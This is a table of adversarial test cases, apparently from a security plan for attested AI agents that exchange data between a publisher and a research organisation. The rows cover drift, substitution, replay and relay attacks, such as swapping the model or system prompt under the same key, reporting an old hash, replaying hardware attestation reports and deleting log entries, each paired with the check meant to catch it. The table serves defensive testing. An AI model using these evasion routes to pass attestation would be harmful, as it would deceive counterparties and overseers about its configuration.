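| Security posture | **Drift:** edit the system prompt, add a tool or swap the model, keeping the same key | Publisher.com refuses at the next scheduled check |
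| Security posture | **Substitution:** run the edited prompt but report the old hash | Publisher.com refuses. A scheme that relies on host-signed reports will fail this test |
| TEE evidence | **Replay:** send yesterday's report on a new connection | The verifier rejects the old nonce |
| TEE evidence | **Relay:** present machine A's report from machine B, without and then with a copied private key | Publisher.com refuses both times, before sending data |
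| Data-handling commitment | **Drift:** put a unique phrase in a dataset, end the session, then search research.org's disks, logs, backups and recorded traffic | The phrase doesn't turn up anywhere the terms forbid. Places the evaluator can't search, such as a model provider's servers, remain untested |
| Opening message | **Replay:** resend a recorded message in a new session | Publisher.com sends no offer |
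| Opening message | **Relay:** forward a message meant for another publisher | Publisher.com refuses because the message names someone else |
| Protocol version | **Substitution:** delete the newest version from the list in transit | The agents stop and don't fall back to the older version |
| Receipt | **Substitution:** change one term after both sides have signed | Both signatures fail |
| Log | **Drift:** delete the most recent entries | The other side's copy of the latest hash exposes the gap |
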